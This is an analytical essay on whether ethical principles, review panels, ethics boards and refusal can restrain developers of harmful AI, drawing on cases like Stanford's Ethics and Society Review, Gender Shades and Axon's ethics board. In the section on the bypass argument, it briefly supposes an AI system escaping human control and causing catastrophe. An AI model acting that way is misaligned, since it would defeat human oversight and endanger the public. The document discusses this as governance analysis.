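# Whether Ethics-Based Governance Can Restrain Harmful AI

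## What ethics-based governance of AI is

Ethics-based governance of artificial intelligence is the attempt to steer the technology through published principles, ethical review, professional norms and refusal to take part, without legal penalties. Companies, governments, universities and professional bodies have tried it, most heavily since 2016. The dispute is over whether ethics can restrain a developer who wants to build a harmful system, or only those who were already inclined to be careful.

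OpenAI hired Chloé Bakalar, formerly chief ethicist at Meta, as its head of ethics in August 2025, and she left in July 2026. An anonymous source told the Financial Times that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that nobody had taken over the post (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn't Replaced*). *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (Irish Times, 2026) counted her departure among several prominent exits within a few weeks.

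If she had stayed and concluded that a planned system would do serious harm, she could have advised against it, argued with the engineers, or resigned in public. Whether any of this would have kept the system off the market depends partly on how much authority OpenAI had given her office, and partly on whether a competitor would have released something similar a few months later.

### Where ethics ends and law begins

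Ethics-based governance of AI relies on norms, which are shared expectations about acceptable conduct. People enforce norms mainly through disapproval and loss of standing, and a developer who does not mind the disapproval faces few other consequences. Binding rules, by contrast, are laws, treaties and licences that carry penalties or inspection. A company that breaks one can lose money or its permission to operate, whatever its managers think of the rule.

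Much of ethics-based governance falls under an older legal term, soft law, which means instruments that guide conduct without binding anyone. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), classes AI principles and guidelines as soft law. Even a text that nearly every government supports can be soft law. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and the OECD (2026) lists it as a global framework that states carry out voluntarily.

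The border between ethics-based governance and law is blurred in places. An employer can dismiss an engineer who ignores the company's ethics policy, which is a real sanction although no court imposes it. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a review of 54 national and international declarations on AI, separates three tiers of enforceability. Declarative ethics states values, procedural ethics adds steps such as impact assessments, and institutionalized ethics has a standing structure behind it. Most disagreement about whether ethics works concerns how often governance gets past the declarative tier.

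The word "ethics" is also not a reliable sign of ethics-based governance. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles published on OpenAI's website up to July 2025 and found "ethics" or a related form in only 16. In the articles from 2024, "ethics" and related forms appeared seven times, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. A safety team with no legal backing depends on persuasion just as an ethics team does, so the definition covers both.

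### The tools and who controls them

Published principles are the cheapest and most common tool of ethics-based governance. The organisation that issues them also interprets them, and can usually rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Haas and Gießler (2020) reviewed more than 160 sets of AI guidelines for *In the realm of paper tigers* and found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten. Principles issued by professional bodies are little more effective than those issued by companies. The IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers, has issued detailed ethical guidance, but Haas and Gießler found that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement it, even though many of their engineers were members.

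Company ethics boards and teams are meant to put the principles into practice. Management decides who sits on them, what they see and whether their advice is binding. Google's 2019 external advisory council consisted of unpaid volunteers who were to meet four times a year, and Google's engineers were free to ignore their recommendations. A board that could veto releases would have more power, but managers who can grant a veto can generally take it back. Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses such bodies, or ethical language, to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing its conduct.

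In ethical review of research, a committee examines a proposal before the work begins, or a conference examines a paper before publication, and either can reject it. Reviewers have more power than advisers because they can withhold approval or publication that the researcher wants. They lack this power over a private laboratory that pays for its own experiments and posts its own results, because it can do without a university's approval or a journal's acceptance.

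Social scientists have also gone into laboratories as part of responsible innovation, a research-policy approach that brings them and the public into technical decisions while engineers can still change course. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes the approach's four aims: anticipating effects, deliberating with outsiders, reflecting on the purposes of the work, and changing its direction or pace in response. The approach has had official support, including in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme. But social scientists in the laboratory can only ask questions and make arguments, and the people who run and fund the project decide how to respond. Genus and Stirling fault the literature for discussing power too little, and report the criticism that public engagement is often marginal while others make the key commitments earlier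 and elsewhere.

Refusal is the one tool that workers control themselves. An engineer can decline a task, and a researcher can quit and say why. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within the same week in February 2026. Refusal hurts the employer if the workers' skills are scarce or if many people refuse together. The worker loses a salary either way, and the employer can dismiss workers first. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers later that year, and they told IBTimes UK that the firings could discourage other staff from raising concerns or working with independent experts (*OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026).

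Even a costly refusal to supply a system may change nothing outside the company. If another developer supplies the same system instead, the first developer is not responsible for it, but the public still faces it.

### Where the approach came from

The idea that technologists should hold back from AI on moral grounds is older than today's AI industry. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves, and that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction. He considered and rejected defensive shields and escape into space. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

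Joy modelled relinquishment on the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which he saw carried forward in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Relinquishment was therefore never a purely ethical programme. Joy wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, reaching into commercial laboratories. To make the inspections work, he wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost".

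He also saw what could defeat the plan. Once a race for these technologies begins, he wrote, it is very hard to end. Uranium and plutonium need mining and refining, while ideas copy freely. In current terms, nuclear weapons have a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments can control access to a technology, and Joy doubted that his three technologies had one. (Advanced AI does have a candidate, in the specialised chips that developers need to train the largest models.)

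The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered him within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), arguing that the developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Critics of ethics-based governance have since used the same premise to question what purpose guidelines serve if somebody will build the technology regardless.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice or fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and the meaning of a principle and what should follow from it often differed between documents.

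Later surveys found more documents with much the same content. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) analysed 200 documents from 37 countries, sorted their contents into 17 principles, and judged most of them generic on practical application. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which Haas and Gießler had used, grew to about 170 entries. AlgorithmWatch closed it to submissions in April 2024 for lack of funds, so no running total exists. The most recent tally, in *Ethics Without Teeth?*, covers fewer documents, all from 2017 to 2025, and finds fairness, accountability, privacy and societal well-being prominent in every region it compares. Principles this general are easy to agree on, because a company can endorse fairness without giving up any of its products.

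Much of the vocabulary of AI ethics comes from medicine. Corrêa and colleagues trace beneficence and non-maleficence, the duties to do good and to avoid harm, to medical ethics and bioethics. Jobin and colleagues worked in a health ethics laboratory in Zurich, and their 84 documents include statements from the American Medical Association and from radiologists' societies. Responsible innovation also draws on biomedicine, through the research on ethical, legal and social implications that developed around the Human Genome Project at the end of the 1980s. AI adopted the vocabulary without medicine's system of licences and disciplinary hearings, so AI developers, unlike doctors, have no right to practise that can be taken away.

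### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual reason for relying on ethics, even though law has penalties, is timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, customers and habits have formed around it, and change has become, in his best-known wording, "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*).

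AI makes both halves of the dilemma worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with what lawyers call the pacing problem, the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. Legislators want evidence of harm before they act, and that evidence emerges once people are using the technology. An ethicist in the laboratory can raise concerns before then, but an objection that rests on no observed harm is easy to dismiss as speculation.

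*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insoluble. In Genus and Stirling's account, he advised making decisions that people can correct later, rather than trying to predict better: keep several technical options alive, prefer designs that tolerate error, and favour many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The AI industry has moved far in the opposite direction, with a handful of leading models and enormous data centres.

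His dilemma also presupposes that a society could control the technology if it knew in time what to do. That assumption is doubtful when developers in several countries are competing, and knowing about the harm early would not be enough.

### What "restrain" can mean

People who argue about whether ethics can restrain AI often have different outcomes in mind. A system that identifies strangers from street-camera footage, for example, could be restrained in four ways. *Preventing* it means ensuring that nobody builds or deploys it. *Reshaping* it means changing the system, perhaps so that it searches only for missing children and deletes every other face. *Delaying* it means that the same system arrives later. *Mitigating* it means reducing the damage it causes without changing the system or its timing, for example by giving people it wrongly identifies a quick way to clear their names.

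The distinction matters because evidence against one outcome is often not evidence against another. If five years of protest delay the camera system's release but don't prevent it, a critic who points to the finished product has shown only that prevention failed.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas draws a related distinction between delaying a technology and withholding it indefinitely. His historical cases show that delay can have odd causes. For example, English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the mills.

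### Who can escape

Restraint also fails in different ways with different actors. The nearest is a competitor in the same market, which can take the contract if one company refuses to sell the camera system to a police force. It may do so simply because it judges the risk differently. But it faces the same press and courts and hires from the same pool of engineers, so an industry-wide norm or a national law can still restrain it.

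A developer in another country is harder to restrain because national law stops at the border. A company may also deliberately move its work to a country whose rules allow it, which is called jurisdiction shopping. Professional norms can spread further than national laws because researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, but these norms weaken where a government wants the technology and rewards those who supply it. Restricting chip exports may still work as a chokepoint if the foreign developer depends on imported chips.

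Disapproval also cannot restrain developers who work in secret or who don't care what others think. Open-weight models make it easier to avoid disapproval, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. A user who has downloaded such a model can remove its safeguards in private, and the original developer's ethics policy can't prevent it.

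A determined developer is a person, company or state that wants a technology enough to accept censure, cost or legal risk to get it. Such developers can turn up in any of the three places, though they tend toward secrecy and defiance. Much of the pessimism about ethics comes from assuming that all developers are determined, and much of the optimism comes from assuming that none are.

### Four positions

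The first position, common among ethicists and social scientists, is that people who join technical work early enough can change what engineers build before any legislature has noticed the problem.

The bypass critique of ethics-based governance is the argument that ethical restraint fails because developers who reject it will build harmful systems anyway. Some theorists have formalized this claim in models of technological races.

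Other critics argue that even companies that profess ethics abandon unenforced principles as soon as those principles threaten revenue or a release date.

Some leading AI companies favor the fourth position. They argue that because somebody will build powerful AI, careful developers should stay at the front of the field, where they can study the dangers directly and influence the standards others follow.

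## The case that ethicists and social scientists can steer technology

People who hold the first position argue that engineers could make many of their decisions differently, including which data to collect, which material to use, what a program should optimise and whom to test it on. An ethicist or social scientist who is present while a decision is still open can change the outcome, and may occasionally persuade the engineers to stop.

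*Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) compares technology development to a river. Upstream, governments and funders decide what research to authorise. Midstream, researchers decide how to do it. Downstream, companies and the public decide whether to adopt the result. The Collingridge dilemma makes control difficult upstream and downstream. Midstream, researchers start to see concrete applications while still adjusting their aims. Yet governments have few policies that reach this stage, and engineers learn in training to leave out social questions so that technical problems stay manageable.

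### Questions at the laboratory bench

Responsible innovation is the broadest attempt to act on this view. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) set out its four aims in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, which they developed partly through work with a British geoengineering project. Responsiveness, the willingness to change course, matters most for steering, because a team can foresee a harm, consult the public and reflect on its own motives without changing what it does.

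Midstream modulation is a way of producing that responsiveness inside a laboratory. A philosopher or social scientist, the "embedded humanist", meets researchers regularly and questions their decisions as they make them. Fisher and colleagues took the deliberately modest word "modulation" from Arie Rip, a scholar of technology policy who thought technical development has so much momentum that outsiders can do little more than adjust what is already happening. Fisher's group expected few chances to change a technology's direction, especially before design work begins, but many chances to make researchers aware that they were making choices. They also thought the method would work best alongside public engagement and other outside pressure.

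Erik Fisher tried this approach over twelve weeks with three graduate engineers in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado in Boulder. He had them describe their decisions under four headings: opportunity, considerations, alternatives and outcome. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) describes one decision that began with the question of whether the laboratory could grow carbon nanotubes inside a fibre. Under considerations, the researcher mentioned the fibre's properties, its size and the experimental procedure, but did not know whether the result would have any use and saw no reason not to try.

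The discussion of alternatives was the useful part of the exchange. Growing nanotubes requires a catalyst, and at first the researcher could think only of ferrocene, an iron compound that was messy to work with. Ferrofluid, a liquid that holds fine magnetic particles, then became another option. The ferrocene experiment failed and the ferrofluid one worked. A doctoral dissertation completed in August 2007 describes growing nanotubes with ferrofluid inside quartz fibres as small as 50 micrometres.

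Besides the new catalyst, the researcher adopted a different disposal method, modified the experimental set-up and drew up safety rules. Fisher recorded such changes in the work of only one of the three engineers, although two who had resisted the exercise came to support it and all three became more aware of the choices in their work. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the study, Fisher was trying only to show that the researchers could change their decisions, and did not try to change any himself.

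The exchange is good evidence that questions alone can change what researchers do in the lab. It is weaker evidence about what happens when ethics and ambition conflict, because the cleaner catalyst also rescued the experiment, so nobody had to give up anything they wanted. The evidence is further limited because Fisher was assessing his own intervention, on only three people.

In a larger programme that followed, ten doctoral students each studied two laboratories. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, report that laboratory researchers usually began by telling the students, in one director's words, "We don't really make decisions around here." After some weeks of structured conversation, the researchers tended to concede that they did, and some changed their habits. Several members of one group went back to wearing lab coats after a visitor's presentation on ethics and safety. In another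 laboratory, a researcher dismissed a discussion about disposing of nanomaterials as a waste of time, but soon afterwards stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting on whether they counted as hazardous waste. The group could not settle the question.

Some discussions went beyond routine matters. A philosopher told one group that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions, and the director suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the research agenda. But a year and a half after another study, that laboratory's director found that only some changes had lasted, and thought they were the ones connected to a student's own research motivations. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) noted that earlier work had shown the method could encourage reflection in universities, but few people had examined whether it suited industry. That is a serious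 gap for AI, because companies build the leading models.

### Stanford's review before funding

An embedded humanist has no power over a researcher who loses interest. Funders do, but they have seldom used it to get researchers to disclose potential harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that the US National Science Foundation, UK Research and Innovation and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme all asked applicants to describe their work's impact. The criteria focused on public benefit, so applicants had little incentive to mention harm.

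Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review gives ethicists and social scientists a way to steer technology. In the university's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a grant they had failed to win. Satz pointed out that institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, consider risks to the participants but not to society. Under US rules, the boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research. A project that trains a surveillance model on existing data may therefore need no ethical approval.

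Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review works. Applicants to a large AI funding programme at Stanford attach a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how the project's design will address them. The programme first selects proposals on merit. At least two members of a panel drawn from fields such as philosophy, medicine, history and computer science then read each selected proposal and rate their concern from one to five. The panel clears some projects at once and asks others for a written response, a meeting or further revision. The programme releases no money until the process ends, but it keeps the final decision.

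In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller seed grants, and eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One of the large grants was for AI tutoring systems. The panel asked what would stop schools from using the systems to replace teachers, and whether software that optimises for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. In response, the researchers changed their plans for the product before building anything. They committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, testing across diverse groups and working with experts in educational equity.

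A proposal to sense workers' stress shows how weak a commitment the panel could accept. The applicants knew that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but they offered only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect their own data but did not address what might happen once somebody commercialised the sensor. The panel approved the project after they promised to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper they published, although an employer who buys such a sensor has no obligation to read those papers.

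Of the 23 seed-grant teams that answered a survey, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues also interviewed 16 grantees, who reported more modest effects. Four named a concrete change they had made, including one who was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six expected the review to influence their work later. One might have changed the project but had already collected the data.

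By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Reviewers found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 per cent of the institute's projects. In one, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, then realised while writing their statement that somebody could use it to design poisons. They proposed to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor its users, but the panel pressed them to do more. The researchers then consulted policymakers, industry and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help.

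This evidence does not establish how much harm the review prevents. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of what researchers thought before the review, and a few applicants had chosen the programme because of it. The 58 per cent figure is based on the researchers' own judgement of an influence they had reason to welcome. Stanford HAI's counts of proposals and types of risk measure the review's reach, not its effect on what people later built. The review also could not have affected anyone who found funding elsewhere.

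Peer review offers a harder test. Reviewers at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere. It compared the versions to see whether the authors had changed the work itself.

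| What changed after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then withdrew those concessions after their papers were rejected. The 17 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of the flags' influence, because some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons and the count omits any who abandoned a project because of a flag, as some may have done.

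This result gives some support to the case for early involvement. Conference reviewers see a project after the authors have collected their data and run their experiments, which is when the theory predicts reviewers will achieve least. Stanford's panel acts earlier, and it can also withhold the researchers' funding. The dropped concessions suggest that this power over funding matters a good deal. If so, early involvement is not enough unless the reviewers also control something the researchers need.

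### Gender Shades and public audits

Critics can also influence a company that has not invited them in. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese face-analysis service, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but about 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

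Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
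| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved sharply within about a year, and the two they had not named performed worse than any of them. The comparison was not an experiment, so the companies may have differed from the start, and those that knew the test could prepare for it. Even so, it is some of the clearest evidence that researchers without legal power can get a company to change a product. The companies also had a commercial reason to make the fix, since a more accurate program is easier to sell.

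Some critics object that an audit of accuracy changes a system but leaves open whether anyone should have it. Bernstein and colleagues point out that an authoritarian state can use perfectly unbiased face recognition to track down dissidents. Campaigners did take up the question of whether anyone should have the technology, and several companies suspended face-recognition sales to the police in 2020.

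### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and many police body cameras, went further than most companies in inviting critics to advise it. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside specialists in technology, policing and civil liberties. The board considered face recognition, which would let a camera identify the people an officer passes. In June 2019 it advised that the technology was not yet reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose.

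This was close to what the first position predicts. The board advised Axon before the product existed, and Axon gave up a feature that some customers might have bought. But the board had objected largely because the technology was not yet reliable enough, which later improvements could fix, and Axon had made no permanent commitment.

The arrangement broke down over another product, a drone armed with a Taser. In spring 2022 Axon consulted the board about a limited police trial of the drones, and the members voted eight to four against it. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan, which included surveillance cameras in schools, went well beyond the trial the board had rejected.

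Smith paused the project on 5 June, after a public outcry. Nine board members announced their resignations the next day, writing that they had lost faith in Axon's willingness to be a responsible partner. Their protest had some effect, since Smith knew of their objections when he announced the pause, but the outcry makes it hard to say how much. Their vote a few weeks earlier had not kept him from announcing the plan.

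Axon then worked with a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The roughly 50 officers who took part received no live alerts, and the police planned to examine the matches afterwards. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the old board, told the Associated Press he was worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and outside scrutiny.

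The Edmonton trial came six and a half years after the board's advice. A critic can call that a failure, because Axon is now testing what its ethicists advised against. The board's defenders can answer that face recognition became more accurate in the meantime, and that the delay spared people whom the 2019 technology would have misidentified. Both are right, because the board delayed the cameras but did not prevent them.

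### Refusing to build

The ethicists at Stanford and Axon mostly tried to improve projects that others had proposed. Critics in a stricter tradition argue that some systems are harmful because of their purpose, so making them more accurate or more private does not remove the harm. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. He objected to putting machines in roles that call for respect, understanding and love between people. He also objected to technologies with irreversible and hard-to-foresee side effects, such as automatic speech recognition, which he thought would make it much easier for governments to monitor conversations.

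Advising on such a system can become ethics washing, because the developer can point to the consultation long after ignoring the advice. Axon's ethics board faced this risk from its first meeting. By resigning, the nine members withdrew their endorsement, the one thing they controlled, but they also lost any say in what happened next.

Refusing to build a weapon has a moral justification whatever the result, because the person who refuses has not built it. But Weizenbaum's own example, speech recognition, gives little reason to expect refusal to protect the public, since engineers went on to put it in phones.

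### The reply to inevitability

Most specialists in the history and sociology of technology reject technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. This belief underlies the usual objection to ethics-based governance, that technology will come whatever ethicists do. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) notes that the specialists have persuaded few others, and that politicians and AI developers talk about AI as an outside force that people can at best surround with guardrails. The essay recommends going back to the political theorist Langdon Winner, who some 25 years earlier had noticed the same gap between academic theories of technology and what nearly everyone else believed.

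The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, points out that AI companies make money from adoption and so benefit when customers think it is inevitable. He offers smartphones as a counterexample to claims of inevitability. For years they seemed a fixed part of adolescence, but American school districts began to ban them as evidence accumulated that they harmed teenagers' mental health. The example gives ethics-based governance only limited support, because the schools used enforceable rules, acted well after the phones had spread, and restricted their use in one setting without affecting their manufacture.

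A better argument is that believing a technology is inevitable can bring it about. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible. The warning helped to start the American bomb project, which aimed to beat Germany to the weapon. As Technology and Society recounts, Germany never mounted a sustained effort, but the Americans, believing they were in a race, built the bomb themselves.

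The history shows that a race can rest on a mistake, but not that the people in it could have known. Szilard had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939, and if he had been right, holding back could have been disastrous. Eisikovits concedes that the argument has force in national security, but warns that it leads governments to overlook agreements with their rivals.

Even people who reject determinism can doubt that ethicists can steer technology. A technology can depend entirely on human choices without any one person being able to control it. If any one of twenty laboratories could build a system, a philosopher who persuades nineteen of them not to still hasn't stopped the twentieth from building it. The case against determinism shows that people could collectively choose otherwise, but someone still has to get them to do so.

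Ethicists have succeeded when the developer was willing to listen or needed something from people who cared about ethics. The Colorado researcher wanted an experiment that worked, Stanford's applicants wanted grants, and Microsoft and IBM had reputations to protect with their customers. Axon listened until its chief executive wanted a product enough to announce it over the board's objection. Supporters of early involvement can fairly say that most developers depend on other people's money or approval, and that carelessness causes a great deal of harm that an outsider's questions might prevent. Ethicists have much less influence over a developer that has its own money and does not want their approval.

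## The case that others will build it anyway

The bypass critique holds that the public gains little when ethicists influence careful developers, because another developer will supply whatever the careful ones withhold. It focuses on the developers that ethicists influence least, those that have their own money and do not want ethicists' approval. Supporters of the critique can still grant that reviewers improved Stanford's tutoring software and that an ethics board helped keep face recognition off Axon's cameras for more than six years.

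Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology is valuable to whoever has it.
2. Several actors are able to build it.
3. At least one of those actors will not accept an ethical norm against building it.
4. One actor is enough to cause the harm.

The conclusion is that an ethical norm will not prevent the harm, however many developers accept it.

Few people on either side deny that advanced AI is valuable or that several companies and governments can build it. The argument depends mostly on the claim that at least one capable actor will reject the norm. Somebody will reject any norm, but that person must also be able to build the system. A hobbyist with no scruples and no data centre cannot train a leading model, and the few organisations that can afford to do so have staff, investors and customers to keep. Critics therefore have to show that some actors are both able and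 willing to break the norm, which is easier for the misuse of an open-weight model than for the development of a new one.

Whether one actor is enough to defeat everyone else's restraint depends on the kind of harm. If an AI system could escape human control and cause a global catastrophe, restraint by other laboratories would matter little. Police face recognition causes harm city by city, so a norm that keeps it out of half the cities still prevents a good deal of harm. The argument is also only about whether governance can prevent harmful AI, not whether it can delay it, reshape it or mitigate its effects.

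### Advocates of the argument

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They argued that a proposal that makes some AGIs safe must also make nearly all the others safe or stop them from doing considerable harm, and said this point is frequently forgotten. They thought a single uncooperative nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that limits in one country could encourage others to move faster, since the first to build AGI might gain an immense economic and military advantage.

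Sotala and Yampolskiy were most critical of relinquishment, the policy Bill Joy had proposed in 2000. The sociologist James Hughes had argued that outlawing a technology only moves the work to other countries. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had cited precedents for giving technologies up: China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT and ozone-destroying CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that Japan fought in the Second World War, that China now has a navy, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. They found no case in which people had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology, and judged relinquishment unviable.

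"For good" is a demanding standard. If McKibben was right about Japan, its restraint lasted for generations, which most people who worry about AI would count as a success. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider restraint hopeless and generally supported regulation, arguing that many technologies have come under international control and that an AGI arms race was among the worst possible outcomes. They added that rules may fail if developers privately regard them as a nuisance and follow only the letter of the law. On their view, law may need the support of ethical persuasion to work, though persuasion cannot replace it.

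The same argument turned up in a large canvass of experts. In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists whether, by 2030, most of the AI systems used by organisations would employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reports that 68 per cent answered no and 32 per cent yes. The 602 participants were not a random sample, so the figures represent only their own opinions.

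The main worries of the 68 per cent were companies that seek profit, governments that seek social control, disagreement over what ethical AI would be, and competition between the United States and China. Only some argued that others would build whatever ethical developers gave up. Brad Templeton, a former chair of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote that giving up AI development just means that rivals build it: "you can only pick a world where you have it or not." Sam Adams, an AI researcher who had spent 24 years at IBM, saw practically no way to force the unethical parts of global society to use AI ethically, and concluded that everyone should have access to the technology so that the well-behaved could defend themselves. The industry analyst Susan Etlinger expected someone to circumvent every ethical principle, but still expected norms on bias and transparency to spread, much as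 seat belts and airbags had. Governments made seat belts compulsory, however, so the comparison gives ethics less support than it seems to.

The forecast runs to 2030, and its wording will make it hard to score even then, because people disagree about which principles serve the public good. Some individual predictions are easier to check. Adams expected access to advanced AI to widen dramatically, and open-weight models have done much to widen it. The law professor Susan Crawford wrote that no institution could impose ethical constraints on developers from outside, a claim that became harder to defend once the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

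The computer scientist Dan Wallach thought that armies might well use autonomous weapons by 2030, even though an ethical stance might rule them out altogether. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while international talks on weapons governance continued. This supports Wallach's view of the effects of competition, but only partly supports his forecast, because human pilots steer many of those drones. One would also expect ethics to do badly in this case, since a state fighting a war is about as determined as a developer can be.

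In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium Magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that campaigns against dangerous AI have sped up its development, because people who warn that a technology could transform the world also advertise its value. He recounts that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by an institute concerned with the dangers of AI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference, and months later were among the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond in the same way, with Washington developing AI for military purposes if campaigners persuade it that AI decides humanity's future.

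This history makes advocacy look risky, but it also undermines the claim that AI was bound to come when it did. If a conference and a few introductions helped create the leading laboratories, their creation depended on persuasion, and other arguments might have led to a different result. Landau-Taylor also does not show what would have happened without the warnings. Other investors might have founded similar companies a few years later for purely commercial reasons.

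### How the chances add up

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether a determined developer exists. Suppose N actors can each build a harmful system, and each independently goes ahead with probability p. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The probabilities in the table are invented to illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real technology.

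| Actors able to build the system | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| Ten, each at 5% | 40% |
| Five at 5%, and five who will never build it | 23% |
| Ten, each at 2.5% | 22% |
| One at 90%, and nine at 5% | 94% |
| One at 90%, and nine who will never build it | 90% |
| One at 50%, and nine at 5% | 68% |

If ethicists persuade five of ten hesitant actors never to build the system, the chance that anyone builds it falls from 40 to 23 per cent. Making all ten half as likely to build it works about as well. But if one of the ten is 90 per cent likely to build it, persuading all nine others lowers the total by only four percentage points, to 90 per cent. Restraint therefore fails against a single determined actor unless somebody can change that actor's mind or take away its means of building the system.

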